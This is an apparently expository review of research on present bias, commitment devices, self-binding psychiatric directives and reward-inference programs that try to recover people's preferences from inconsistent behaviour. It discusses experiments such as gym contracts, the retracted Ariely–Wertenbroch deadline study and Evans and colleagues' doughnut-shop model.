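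The members don't seem to have misread the offers. Those who expected to make frequent visits thought they were more likely to meet a contract to go more and less likely to meet one to go less, which suggests that they could tell the two apart. Few failed the attention checks, and 95% answered two arithmetic questions correctly. Carrera and colleagues think that many members misjudged what the contracts were worth to them, or felt some pressure to accept a challenge. Either problem would also affect decisions to accept contracts to go more, so an observer can't take those decisions at face value, even when a person accepts only that kind.

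The researchers used another measure to show that the members did want to exercise more. They asked each member how often she would visit if paid a certain amount per visit, and how much that incentive was worth to her. Someone who is content with what her later self will do should value a small incentive at roughly what she expects to earn from it. At $1 per visit, members expected to make 12.92 visits on average, earning $12.92, but they valued the incentive at $18.30. The extra $5.38 suggests that they also valued being pushed to go. Some of it might reflect a wish to look keen, so the researchers made a second estimate without the $1 incentive. In that estimate, members valued each extra visit by their later selves at $1.78.

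This measure was almost unrelated to who accepted the contracts. To make some members more aware of their own behaviour, the researchers told them how often they had visited in the past and that people at this gym tended to overestimate their future visits. These members then placed more value on being pushed to go, but were 8 percentage points less likely to accept a contract to go more.

Refusing the contract may have been sensible. A member who is 90% sure of making 12 visits would lose $8 on average by staking the $80, while one who is 50% sure would lose $40. Seeing her habits clearly may therefore make the contract less attractive to a member, even if she wishes she could change them. So people can refuse commitment because they understand their self-control problem, not only because they are unaware of it.

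### Commitments that do not help

Even when people bind themselves, they often don't carry out their plan. Half of the locked savings accounts in the Philippines never received a deposit beyond the 100 pesos (about $2) needed to open one. But after a year, average savings had grown by 411 pesos more among everyone offered an account than in the comparison group, a difference of about 81% of what the offered group had started with. The owners of 109 of the 110 accounts that reached their chosen date left the money in. They may have approved of the commitment afterwards, but someone with 100 pesos in an account may not have bothered to collect it.

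Gym members did less well out of their contracts. The contract for 12 visits added 3.51 visits among people who had wanted it (and 4.04 among people who had not), but 35% of those who wanted it missed the target and got nothing. Judging by members' long-run preferences, Carrera and colleagues estimate that the average person who chose a contract was worse off:

| Visits required in four weeks | Members who accepted | Average loss to those who accepted |
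|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64% | $7.91 |
| 12 | 49% | $18.69 |
| 16 | 32% | $10.51 |

One reason is that members overestimated how often they would go. Without any incentive, they expected to make 11.5 visits and made 7.2. In the model with β, the researchers estimate that members gave later benefits 55% of their full weight but expected to give such benefits 84% in the future.

People can also make a commitment that is too weak. *When Commitment Fails* reports a field experiment in which people on low incomes chose both a savings plan and the penalty for breaking it. Average savings rose considerably, but 55% of clients broke their plan and lost money. Ana, for example, needs an immediate penalty of more than 1 unit to make her write. If she underestimates her present bias and thinks that writing will feel only 0.2 worse than not writing, she will expect a penalty of 0.5 to be enough. When the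 day comes, she still doesn't write, and she incurs the penalty. An observer would be right that she had favored the plan, but she would have been better off without the offer.

For two decades, the best-known evidence on this subject was Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch's *Procrastination, deadlines, and performance* (2002). In one study, 99 professionals on an executive course had to write three short papers by either evenly spaced deadlines or deadlines they set themselves. In another, 60 students had three weeks to proofread three documents, with evenly spaced deadlines, deadlines they set themselves, or a single deadline at the end.

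The results are no longer usable. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (2026), Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson analysed the data from the proofreading study. Among other anomalies, they found that 18 of the 20 students with a single deadline had corrected exactly the same number of errors in each of the three documents as another student. They concluded that someone had severely tampered with the data or fabricated them, and they reached a similar conclusion about the other study. According to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026), the journal withdrew the paper on 2 September 2026, after Wertenbroch, who had never had the data, asked it to. Ariely said that the data could not be trusted and that he wasn't sure how this had happened.

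In *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*, Hyndman and Bisin (2025) repeated the proofreading study with 124 people. Participants earned 20 cents for each error they found and lost $2 for each day a document was late. An earlier deadline could therefore cost them money but never earn them any, and they could hand in work early without one. Yet about nine in ten of those who could set their own deadlines chose binding ones, on average 11.6, 7.8 and 4.2 days before the end.

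The deadlines made no detectable difference to how many errors people found, how late they were or how much they earned. Many participants never finished. Even with evenly spaced deadlines, which had the highest submission rate, people handed in only 52% of the documents. Wertenbroch now treats whether people want to restrict themselves and whether these deadlines help as separate questions. He thinks later research has confirmed that people do want to restrict themselves, but his paper no longer provides any evidence on whether the deadlines help.

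Deadlines can even make people less likely to finish their work. Hyndman and Bisin describe an experiment by Nicholas Burger and colleagues, who offered students $95 for logging 75 hours of study in five weeks. More than 60% succeeded when they could spread the hours as they liked, but only about 40% did when they also had to meet weekly targets. In an earlier experiment of their own, Hyndman and Bisin refused late work, and people with deadlines completed fewer tasks than people without them. Many had waited until close to the deadline and then found the task harder than they expected.

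### Other reasons for changing one's mind

A person can abandon a plan without having present bias. Ana may drop her plan to work on a report because she learns on Monday that her manager no longer needs it, or because she has to look after a sick child. She would have made the same decision on Sunday if she had known, so her Sunday and Monday selves don't conflict.

Augenblick and colleagues designed their experiment to limit such explanations. Everyone did ten tasks of each kind before planning and ten more before revising, so they knew what the work was like both times. Unexpected events should lead people to increase their planned work about as often as they reduce it, unless the surprises mostly go one way. The researchers classed 56% of people as present-biased about work and 29% as biased in the other direction. This imbalance supports present bias as an explanation of the average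 change, but it doesn't show why any one person revised their plan.

Circumstances may matter more for money. In the Philippines, women who were having a good month and expected a lean one in six months were more likely to be patient now and impatient later, possibly because they expected to need cash more urgently by then. Ashraf and colleagues found no similar explanation for the reversals that look like present bias. Those answers also predicted who wanted a locked account, which the researchers argue wouldn't happen if the answers were careless or reflected doubts about whether the later payment would arrive.

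Another reason choices about money can be a poor guide to present bias is that people don't have to spend a payment on the day they receive it. Augenblick and colleagues also asked the same participants to divide money between dates, and estimated a β between 0.97 and 0.99, compared with 0.89 for work. Participants who were more present-biased about work weren't noticeably more present-biased about money.

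Some of these answers may not come from an impatient self. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) argue that people often seem to discount money hyperbolically because they find delayed payments hard to evaluate. Suppose someone's considered view is that a payment loses 4% of its value with each month of delay. To her, $100 in one month is worth $96 today, and $100 in two years is worth about $37.50. If she can't do the calculation and makes cautious guesses nearer the middle, she might say $90 and $50. An economist who took these answers literally would conclude that she discounts by 10% a month over a short delay and by less than 3% a month over a long one, and would mistake her cautious guesses for impatience about the near future.

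To test this idea, Enke and colleagues removed the delay. They asked people to value immediate payments that required the same kind of calculation, such as $100 shrunk by 4% a number of times. The answers showed nearly the same hyperbolic pattern. The pattern was stronger in people who chose inconsistently or felt unsure of their answers, and it grew when the researchers made the questions more complicated.

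Because low confidence may not indicate error, the tasks without delay are the stronger evidence, though some people may have treated an immediate payment as if it were delayed. If Enke and colleagues are right, an observer who sides with the "impatient self" in these choices is mistaking an arithmetic error for a preference.

Their published claim is limited to money, and it applies less easily to the Greek letters and Tetris tasks. Participants in those tasks compared the same two workdays, a week apart, both when they made the plan and when they revised it. Any trouble they had evaluating a week's delay should have affected both decisions about equally, and it gives them no particular reason to do less work when the day came.

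### Looking for a tie-breaker in the shopping basket

When a reversal does reflect a real conflict, a person's other choices may help settle it. Sadoff and colleagues made three estimates of how much their customers valued features of food, using the advance orders, the choices at the door, and only the foods a customer had treated the same way both times. Suppose a customer exchanges spinach for crisps, but the foods she consistently accepts are all low in fat and the foods she consistently rejects are all high in fat. By the third estimate, the exchange probably made her worse off.

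As expected, the first two measures disagreed. The typical customer who made exchanges lost about 5% by the values in her advance order and gained about 5% by her values at the door. By the third measure, half of these customers had made themselves worse off, so the foods they were consistent about didn't systematically favour either the advance order or the exchanges.

This goes further than Bernheim and Rangel's rule, which would leave the spinach and the crisps unranked. But it requires an extra assumption, that we can infer what a customer values in the foods she exchanged from what she values in the ones she never exchanged. Fat may matter differently to her in crisps than in cheese, and the assumption is most doubtful for the foods she was tempted to exchange.

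The researchers used the estimates to compare policies. Making everyone keep their advance order would leave about 15% of customers worse off judged by the advance values, and about 30% judged by the values at the door. If the rule applied only to people whose exchanges looked harmful by the third measure, those figures would fall to 0.2% and 7%. Offering optional commitment would make no difference to about 80% of customers, mainly because most of those who accepted weren't going to exchange anything.

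### When the plan is the mistake

Both the long-run standard and the usual interpretation of commitment treat the plan as what the person wants and the delay as a lapse. But someone who sees that she keeps breaking her plans could start planning to do less. The economist Matthew Gibson and co-authors used this possibility to distinguish present bias from underestimating how busy one will be. If Ana is only present-biased, reminding her how often she has put off work gives her no new reason to want less of it done on Monday. If she wrongly expected Monday to be free, the reminder should change her plan.

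Gibson and co-authors gave people information about their own past choices, and the responses ruled out present bias as the only cause of the inconsistency. The responses were consistent with optimism. Optimism could also help explain why so few people want commitment, since a person who expects a free evening sees no need for a penalty for delaying. The researchers suggest that showing people their own past choices could reduce procrastination.

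The gym experiment also suggests a real conflict. Members valued the push more highly after seeing their record, as people would if they had underestimated their own reluctance and still wanted to overcome it. If they had overestimated their visits only because they forgot how busy they would be, seeing the record would have given them no reason to pay more for a push.

An experimenter could look for the same difference in Ana after she sees how often she has put off reports. She might ask her friend to hold the $50, which would suggest that she regards the delays as the mistake. Or she might tell her manager on Sunday that the report will be ready on Thursday. In that case her old plans were the mistake, and an assistant that had held her to them would have been enforcing a bad forecast of her week.

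## Surveys of which side people take in their own conflicts

An observer who sees Ana hand over the $50 or promise the report for Thursday still has to infer which side of the conflict she is on. Some researchers ask people directly whether they side with the part of themselves that makes plans or the part that abandons them.

Thaler and Sunstein thought it was obvious which side people take in their own conflicts, at least over health. In *Nudge*, they ask how many people make a New Year's resolution to smoke more, drink more martinis or eat more chocolate doughnuts. Grubiak, Isoni and colleagues (2022), in *Taking the New Year's Resolution Test seriously*, point out that people who make resolutions may still differ in how much they care about keeping them. Someone who skips a run may have failed to control herself, or may have decided that being spontaneous mattered more that day.

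### Self-control and spontaneity

Grubiak and colleagues showed 240 people in the UK 32 statements, mostly about food, exercise and leisure. People rated how well they recognised themselves in each one, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely well). Half the statements favoured self-control and half favoured spontaneity. These are some of the average ratings:

| | Favouring self-control | Favouring spontaneity |
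|---|---|---|
| Wishes | I wish I took more exercise: 5.2 | I wish I felt less bad about lazing around: 4.3 |
| Regrets | I often regret ordering dessert: 2.7 | After a healthy dish, I often wish I'd chosen something tastier: 3.8 |
| Principles | It's important to be able to resist temptation: 4.8 | Occasional treats make me happy, even if they're bad for me: 5.9 |

The eight wishes for more self-control averaged 4.29, and the eight wishes for less self-control averaged 3.65. Grubiak and colleagues do not report how many people made each wish. But when they combined the 24 statements about everyday wishes and regrets, a sizeable majority leaned towards self-control and a large minority towards spontaneity.

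They conclude that people favoured spontaneity about as often and as strongly as self-control. That conclusion depends on which statements they chose, and they acknowledge that the two sets aren't exact opposites. A person who sides with her planner could also agree with some of the spontaneity statements. Ana, for example, might wish she felt less bad about lazing around and still want to do less of it. The differences between people are better evidence, because everyone rated the same statements.

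Most people surveyed agreed both that it is important to stick to long-term plans and that there is no harm in an occasional break from an exercise routine. An observer who assumed that the planner is the real person, and always sided with the planner, would therefore enforce a stricter rule than most of these people accept. The observer could not rely on their general principles either, because people's views on the importance of self-control in life had no detectable relationship to their everyday wishes and regrets.

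### Desires as they happen

Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012), in *Everyday Temptations*, asked people about their desires much closer to when they felt them. For a week, 205 adults in and around Würzburg, Germany, most of them students, carried a device that signalled seven times a day. At each signal they reported any desire they had felt in the last half hour, whether they had tried to resist it, whether they had acted on it, and how much it conflicted with their other goals.

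Participants reported 7,827 desires, most often to eat, sleep or drink. About 47% conflicted with another goal at least mildly, but only 9% did so strongly. People tried to resist 42% of their desires and acted on 48%. They acted on 17% of the desires they resisted and 70% of those they didn't. Resistance usually seems to have worked, though people may have resisted mainly when they expected to succeed.

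People who scored high on a self-control questionnaire reported fewer conflicts and resisted their desires less often. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that these people arrange their lives to avoid temptation. An observer therefore shouldn't assume that someone who rarely struggles has sided with her impulses.

Grubiak and colleagues also describe a similar study, in which Delaney and Lades asked 142 people to reconstruct the previous day. On average, a participant had about ten desires that conflicted with a goal, resisted five or six of them, and gave in to two of those. In the remaining four or five cases, the person recognised the conflict but didn't resist. Some may have thought the desire was worth it, while others may have expected to give in anyway. Counting every departure from a goal as a failure of self-control could therefore produce many more failures than the two in which the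 person tried to resist and failed.

### Asking doctors to overrule a later refusal

The stakes are much higher when people with bipolar disorder decide how doctors should treat them in a future crisis. Severe episodes of mania or depression can leave them unable to make decisions about treatment, though they usually regain this ability when they recover. Some want to sign a self-binding directive, which tells doctors to treat them during a severe episode even if they refuse at the time.

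*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list. Of the 932 people with a diagnosis who completed it, 77% thought self-binding was a good idea, 10% thought it wasn't, and 13% were undecided. The researchers analysed the reasons that 565 of these respondents gave.

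Among the supporters who gave reasons, 89% said illness distorts their thinking. One described becoming convinced during episodes that suicidal thoughts were their true desires, and afterwards feeling extraordinarily grateful to be alive. Some supporters saw the directive as a way to gain control. One wrote, "It gives back the power to me." This person had already given staff permission to detain them.

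About half of the opponents had practical objections, for example that a person might change their mind while well and forget to update the document. Forty per cent said their thinking could still be valid when they were ill, and the same share thought that overruling them could violate their rights or autonomy. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," one wrote. Another enjoyed being manic, got a lot done, and behaved far more destructively when depressed, but expected a psychiatrist to press for treatment of both states. A few opponents worried instead that a directive might prevent doctors from giving care the person needed.

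Among those who gave reasons, 36% of supporters had been formally detained, compared with 25% of opponents, so support did not come only from people who had never experienced forced treatment. Unlike a healthy person signing a directive about dementia, many supporters had been ill and recovered, and could judge both states from experience.

The 77% figure is less reliable than the reasons respondents gave. Fewer than 6% of the people on the mailing list completed the survey, even counting carers, and those who did were mostly white, female and well educated. Respondents were told that some people think self-binding is a good idea, then asked whether the contents of a care plan should stand even if the person no longer agreed with them. The question didn't mention force, so some people may have said yes with something milder than forced treatment in mind.

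*Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) compared studies of patients, professionals and others in Germany, the Netherlands and the UK. Most participants thought the directives were desirable if safeguards could deal with the problems. Few raised the philosophers' worry that the person who signs and the person who refuses might be different selves. They were more concerned about practical matters, such as how to tell whether a patient showing early warning signs has lost the capacity to decide. Of the three legal systems examined, only the Dutch one had explicit rules for such directives, and getting authorisation could take more than four weeks, by which time the chance to intervene early may have passed.

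Supporters generally want doctors to follow their earlier preferences because they expect illness to impair their judgement, not just because those preferences came first. Their answers therefore give an observer little reason to side with Sunday's Ana over Monday's, who wants something different but can still understand the report, the deadline and the consequences of delay.

### What observers call the true self

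Many of the supporters described their healthy thinking as authentic. Experiments suggest that when people make similar judgements about others, their answers depend heavily on what they themselves approve of. In 2014 George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe published experiments in which people read about someone who had changed and judged whether the change came from that person's true self. In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated two of the experiments with 803 Americans.

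In the first, each participant read about four changes for the better and four for the worse, such as a parent improving or becoming worse. On average, participants attributed 2.7 of the four good changes and 2.1 of the four bad ones to the true self, so the tendency to attribute good changes to it more often was clear but not absolute.

The second experiment used changes that liberals and conservatives tend to judge differently. For example, an atheist became religious, or someone who had denied global warming began supporting the environment. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how far each change showed the true self emerging:

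| Participants | Changes in a liberal direction | Changes in a conservative direction |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Both groups read the same stories, and each was more likely to think that a stranger shared its values deep down. The effect was much larger than in the original experiment.

These stories didn't say which side the person endorsed on reflection, so participants may have fallen back on their own values. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, argues that they would still rely largely on their own values if they knew. In his first example, which resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't, and most people think the craving isn't part of her true self. In the reverse case, she feels a strong aversion to heroin and wishes she could lose it so that she could fit in with friends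 who use it. According to Knobe, people then tend to see the aversion as part of her true self, although she rejects it on reflection.

Knobe also describes a case in which neither side seems better. Sandra keeps staying up at night to read about one subject, but always concludes on reflection that she should study another. He reports that most people see her unreflective pull toward the first subject as closer to her true self. His article gives no figures for these cases, so it's hard to tell how strong the tendency is.

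None of this refutes Frankfurt, because a theory of whose preferences should count doesn't have to match what observers call the true self. But it may explain why his theory seems so convincing when the example is heroin. It may also explain why readers, who know that Huck Finn's sympathy for Jim is right and his conscience is wrong, feel that the sympathy is the real Huck.

A doctor, relative or economist who claims to know what someone really wants may therefore be describing what they think the person ought to want. Agreement among observers is weak evidence against this, because people with the same politics also agree with one another. Mindermann and Armstrong inferred that people interpret behaviour using shared assumptions. One of these may be that other people are good deep down, but that assumption doesn't produce agreement when observers disagree about what is good.

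A third party can test their own judgement by imagining that the two sides had swapped preferences. A psychiatrist who says that a directive should prevail because it expresses the patient's healthy self can ask whether they would also follow a healthy patient's request to leave a harmless manic episode untreated. If they wouldn't, they may have a good reason, such as doubting that the episode will stay harmless, but the reason can't simply be that the healthy self is the real one.

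### The effect of asking in a calm moment

People can misjudge their own conflicts too. Surveys usually reach them when they are calm, which favours the planner, just as asking Ravi after lunch favours the apple. Grubiak and colleagues deliberately asked for calm judgements. Before the main questions, half their participants recalled a memorable meal and half recalled an effort they had made for their health. The two groups' overall scores were almost identical, but remembering a good meal is much less tempting than having one in front of you.

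This bias probably makes the support for spontaneity more impressive, because those people defended it when they weren't facing a temptation. It makes the support for self-binding directives harder to interpret. Most people who took that survey were probably well at the time, so the 77% mainly reflects what people think when they are well, which is one of the two states in conflict.

Hofmann and colleagues reduced the problem by asking about desires within half an hour of when people felt them. Still, participants had to stop and think about their goals, and they rated the conflict only after reporting whether they had resisted and acted. Someone who had just eaten cake could have played down the conflict to excuse herself, or exaggerated it out of guilt.

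People may also give the answer that sounds respectable. Telling a researcher that you wish you exercised more is easier than making a commitment, which people often refuse when it has a price. Hofmann and colleagues found that a conflict was more likely to lead to resistance when other people were present. But resistance was less common when others were already doing the tempting thing (28% of desires, compared with 38%), so the presence of others doesn't always favour the planner. In Lee and Feldman's experiments, participants were also somewhat more likely to attribute a change to the true self if they thought it fitted social norms.

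Anonymous surveys, like the one on directives, should reduce the pressure to sound respectable, but they can't remove the effect of asking people when they are calm. Researchers could also ask people in the middle of a temptation, which might work for Ravi and his crisps. With self-binding directives, asking again during an episode wouldn't do much to settle which side people take, because they sign the directives expecting to answer differently then and not wanting doctors to act on that answer.

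## Computer models that infer preferences from biased behaviour

Researchers can avoid asking people at the wrong moment by not asking them at all. In reward inference, a program works only from what people do. It considers many possible goals, calculates how someone with each goal would behave, and gives the most weight to the goals that make the observed behaviour likely. As the proofs about mirror-image planners showed, this gets nowhere without an assumption about how goals lead to actions. The usual one is that people choose well apart from random noise, so that the better an option is for them, the more often they choose it:

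chance of choosing x = e^(αu(x)) ÷ the sum of e^(αu) over all the options.

Here u(x) is the value of x to the person. If α is 0, they choose at random, and the larger α is, the more reliably they take the best option.

Suppose α is 1 and Ravi values the apple at 8 and the crisps at 6, as he does when he gives later benefits their full weight. The formula then predicts that he will take the apple at about 88% of lunches. He would take crisps five days running only about once in 40,000 weeks, so if he does, the program will infer that he prefers crisps or that he chooses almost at random.

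A program that allows for present bias can explain Ravi's lunches another way. With a β of 0.5, the crisps are worth 6 at lunchtime and the apple 5, so Ravi would take crisps 73% of the time, and would do so five days running in about one week in five. Someone with no present bias who likes crisps 1 unit more than apples would do the same. Telling the two apart requires data on what Ravi orders a week ahead. With present bias he would order the apple 73% of the time, and the crisps-lover would order it 27% of the time, so each order for an apple multiplies the odds in favour of present bias by about 2.7. These orders still wouldn't show which choice is the mistake, because Bernheim's reversed reading, in which Ravi's error is in how he plans, fits the orders and lunches equally well.

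### The café and the doughnut shop

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that infers a person's goals, beliefs and bias together. They objected to treating every poor choice as noise. A program could accurately predict that someone who wishes to quit smoking will smoke every day, and still be wrong about what that person values.

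The examples take place on a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice sets off along the shortest route to the café, passes a doughnut shop, and goes in. This is odd whatever she likes best. If she wanted the café, she should have kept walking, and if she wanted doughnuts, the other branch was nearer to where she started. But a naive person with present bias might do this. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnuts.

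Suppose a doughnut is worth 6 to Alice and a meal at the café is worth V, and she divides the value of anything d steps away by 1 + d. The café is six steps away, the doughnut shop on the route is four steps away, and the other branch is three steps away in the opposite direction. She sets off for the café rather than the nearer branch only if V ÷ 7 is more than 6 ÷ 4, so V must be above 10.5. At the doughnut shop's door, with the café two steps further on, she gives in only if V ÷ 3 is less than 6, so V must be below 18. We can therefore infer that the meal is worth between 1.75 and 3 times as much to her as a doughnut.

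Evans and colleagues' program reaches this kind of conclusion without knowing in advance whether Alice has present bias. It works in three steps:

1. It lists possible people. Each has particular tastes, beliefs about which places are open, a discount rate and a level of noise, and is naive, sophisticated or free of present bias.
2. For each possible person, it calculates the chance that they would take the observed route.
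3. It combines these chances with how plausible each person was beforehand, and adds up the results to get the probability of any particular claim, such as that Alice prefers the café.

Several explanations usually fit the same behaviour. Alice may be naive, or her choices may just be very noisy. If the noodle shop is closed, someone who takes Beth's route may have been heading there without knowing it was closed.

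In another example, the program's input is three trips by the same person. She gets doughnuts on two of them and goes to the café on the other, taking Beth's roundabout route. A program that ignores present bias infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. Evans and colleagues' program gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because the detour makes sense for someone who expects to be tempted.

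That is only a little better than even odds, and the figure would be higher if the program were set to assume less noise. "Prefers" here means prefers by the long-run criterion, so the program's designers had already decided to count discounting as a bias.

### What agreement with onlookers shows

Evans and colleagues compared the program's answers with the judgements of people who saw the same routes, because the walker was imaginary and had no real preferences to use as a check.

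In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the area and saw earlier trips suggesting that she preferred the café. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it. Another 71 people wrote their own explanations without this background. They were more likely to suggest that the walker didn't know about the nearer doughnut shop, thought the noodle shop was open, or preferred one branch to the other. The program's three leading explanations for each route were the same as the people's.

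In the last experiment, which used the three trips, 54% of 50 people thought the walker preferred the café. Evans and colleagues describe this as a majority that agreed with their program, and give a margin of error of 7 percentage points. But for a sample of 50, 7 points is about one standard error. The usual 95% margin would be about 14 points, so the result is compatible with an even split. It does suggest that people weren't just counting trips, since nearly all of them would then have said doughnuts. The 54% is close to the program's 0.59, but this means little because 0.59 is the program's confidence in a single answer, not a share of people.

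Agreement with onlookers shows at most that a program interprets behaviour as people do, and people can all make the same error. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked language models to predict people's choices in nearly 10,000 problems involving gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always taking the gamble with the highest average payoff, whereas people's real choices correlated at only 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions were closer to the human choices when the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would do.

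In a separate task, the model saw which set of objects someone had chosen and inferred what they liked. Its answers correlated at 0.97 with those of human onlookers. Liu and colleagues conclude that language models and onlookers both assume people are more rational than people really are. They count maximising the average payoff as rational, though a person can sensibly turn down a risky gamble. The models they tested are also now old. But the results show that a program can match onlookers' interpretations of choices almost perfectly and still predict choices badly.

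Onlookers may also have favoured the café because they approve of vegetables, just as people tend to see their own values in a stranger's true self. Evans and colleagues could have tested this by swapping the two places, so that the walker took a detour to avoid the café. They said that finding a better standard than human judgement was a priority for later work.

### When a bias helps and when it misleads

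A better standard needs people whose goals the researchers already know. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated such people in *Human irrationality*. They pointed out that collecting data on real people's behaviour and goals wouldn't solve the problem, because researchers would first have to work out the goals and could be wrong about which biases had affected the answers.

In one study, researchers started with a simulated person who plans perfectly and changed one part of the planning at a time. The changes produced simulated people who were short-sighted, were too optimistic, overestimated their control over events, or gave extra weight to losses. A program that knew each person's exact bias then inferred their goals. In 20 randomly generated environments, every bias except the extra weight on losses could, at the right strength, make the inference more accurate than it was for a perfectly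 rational person.

A bias can make people's goals easier to infer because it makes people with different goals behave differently. In a driving simulation, far-sighted drivers merged between two cars in much the same way whether or not they cared much about speed. Short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake, while those who cared less merged. Watching the most short-sighted driver removed about half of a computer program's uncertainty about which of four goals the driver had, compared with less than 1% for the most far-sighted driver.

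Alice's walk shows the same thing. If she didn't discount and went straight to the café, an observer would learn only that she valued it at more than 6. Because she stops for a doughnut, the observer can work out that she values the café at between 10.5 and 18, but only by knowing exactly how she discounts.

When Chan and colleagues' program wrongly modelled a biased person as rational apart from noise, its estimate of the person's preferences could end up worse than its initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person might take a small nearby reward because they can't see far enough ahead to notice a large one. The program would infer that they valued the small reward nearly as much as the large one, and its confidence in this would grow with more observations.

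Still, the program often did better when it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength than when it assumed random noise. The same was true when it confused two forms of short-sightedness, one in which later rewards count for less and one in which rewards beyond a certain point don't count. So an assistant might not need to measure Ana's β exactly, but it would still need to identify her present bias rather than conclude that she is just lukewarm about the report.

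### How wrong a model can be

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a small error in a model of human behaviour can lead to a large error in the goals inferred from it. When actions can vary continuously, as with how hard someone presses a pedal, a hypothetical person can differ from the model by as little as you like, and the program's estimate of their goals can still have a squared error more than half the largest possible.

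The invented person is contrived, because they behave unusually only in the exact actions the program happens to have seen. Hong and colleagues therefore looked for conditions that rule such people out. Roughly, improving an option should never make it less attractive. Someone who prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate has improved. Under a precise version of this condition, the average error about goals is at most a constant times the error in the model, so better models of people reliably lead to better inferences.

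The researchers also collected data from ten people playing a computer game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. As a result, a program that estimated the pad's location by assuming near-perfect play got it wrong. Its estimate improved steadily as they made its model of the players more realistic.

This is encouraging, but a landing pad is an easy goal to study because nobody disputes where it is. Hong and colleagues also assume the behaviour fits only one goal, which excludes cases like the two women at the gym, who behaved identically for different reasons. The condition about better options can fail even in a simple navigation problem.

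In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out how far behaviour can depart from each of the standard models before the inferences go wrong. They don't expect anyone to build a perfect model, because that would require answering many of the main questions in psychology. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) explain an earlier result of Skalse and Abate's in *Supervised Reward Inference*. Even with unlimited data, the noise assumption lets a model reliably identify the best course of action only if people take the best action more often than any other, which someone who puts off a worthwhile report every day does not do.

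A program that infers the wrong preferences may still predict behaviour accurately. Suppose Ana revises every evening for 29 days and sits an exam on the 30th. A program that infers she loves revising correctly predicts her behaviour on 29 of the 30 days. A program that correctly attributes her revision to the exam, but wrongly predicts that she will take a few evenings off, could easily score worse. The first program's mistake becomes obvious only when circumstances change, for instance if the college cancels the exam and the program still predicts that she will revise.

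### Newer methods

Most of this work was complete by 2024, but researchers still needed an accurate model of bias, which nobody had. Schwarzer and colleagues try to do without one by training a program on many examples of behaviour paired with the goals behind it, so that it learns to infer goals directly from behaviour. The method can handle any degree of clumsiness, and even gestures, as long as the examples resemble the behaviour the program will be given later. On simulated robot-arm tasks, the program inferred goals about as accurately as the behaviour allowed.

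The examples are hard to get. Researchers can assign a goal to someone moving a robot arm, but they would have to label Ana's evenings of television with what she really wanted. If they used her Sunday plans as the labels, the program would learn to favour those plans over her choices in the moment. If they used the choices instead, it would learn that she never makes mistakes.

Other researchers have modelled causes of error besides present bias. A driver who doesn't slow down for a cyclist may be reckless or may not have seen the cyclist. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) present a method for estimating from people's actions what they attend to. They tested it on computer-simulated drivers in real traffic scenes recorded by the driverless-car company Waymo.

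A person may also choose badly because they are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering that they most enjoy thrillers. If the viewer's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, a recommender can do almost as well as the viewer by copying their latest choice. But no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how much more the viewer likes thrillers than comedies, because someone who always picks thrillers might prefer them by a little or a lot. If the viewer's choices stay noisy in the usual way, the recommender can infer how strong the preference is from how often the viewer picks each kind.

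Abdel Sadek and colleagues' guarantees depend on the person eventually learning to act on what they like. A naive procrastinator may never learn this, and copying their latest choice would then only repeat the procrastination.

Language models can suggest explanations that a programmer hasn't listed. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) also uses the example of a walker choosing between restaurants. A language model suggests what the walker might prefer and estimates how likely each movement would be under each suggestion. The method then updates the probabilities of those suggestions much as Evans and colleagues' program did. This could help with explanations like those people gave for Beth's behaviour, such as that she wrongly thought a noodle shop was open. But the language model's estimates may include the assumption of rationality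 that Liu and colleagues found.

*Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024) tested whether a language model could learn an individual decision maker's preferences from past choices well enough to give advice on new problems. The model did so reliably in some cases but persistently failed in others.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) also applies the method to language models. The researchers told models to adopt 24 sets of priorities, such as caring about the environment or about equal payoffs. They then inferred each model's preferences along with its errors, including short-sighted planning, repeating the previous action and occasional lapses.

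The preferences inferred from 15 standard tests didn't consistently predict what language models did in three games where priorities conflicted. Preferences inferred from one game predicted behaviour in the others better than chance, which is some evidence that the method picks up more than the quirks of a single task. Language models aren't people, but the result is a reason to be cautious about relying on tests that measure one concern at a time. If Ana says she values both her career and her evenings, an observer doesn't yet know what she'll do when she has to choose between them.

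### Letting the person say what counts as a bias

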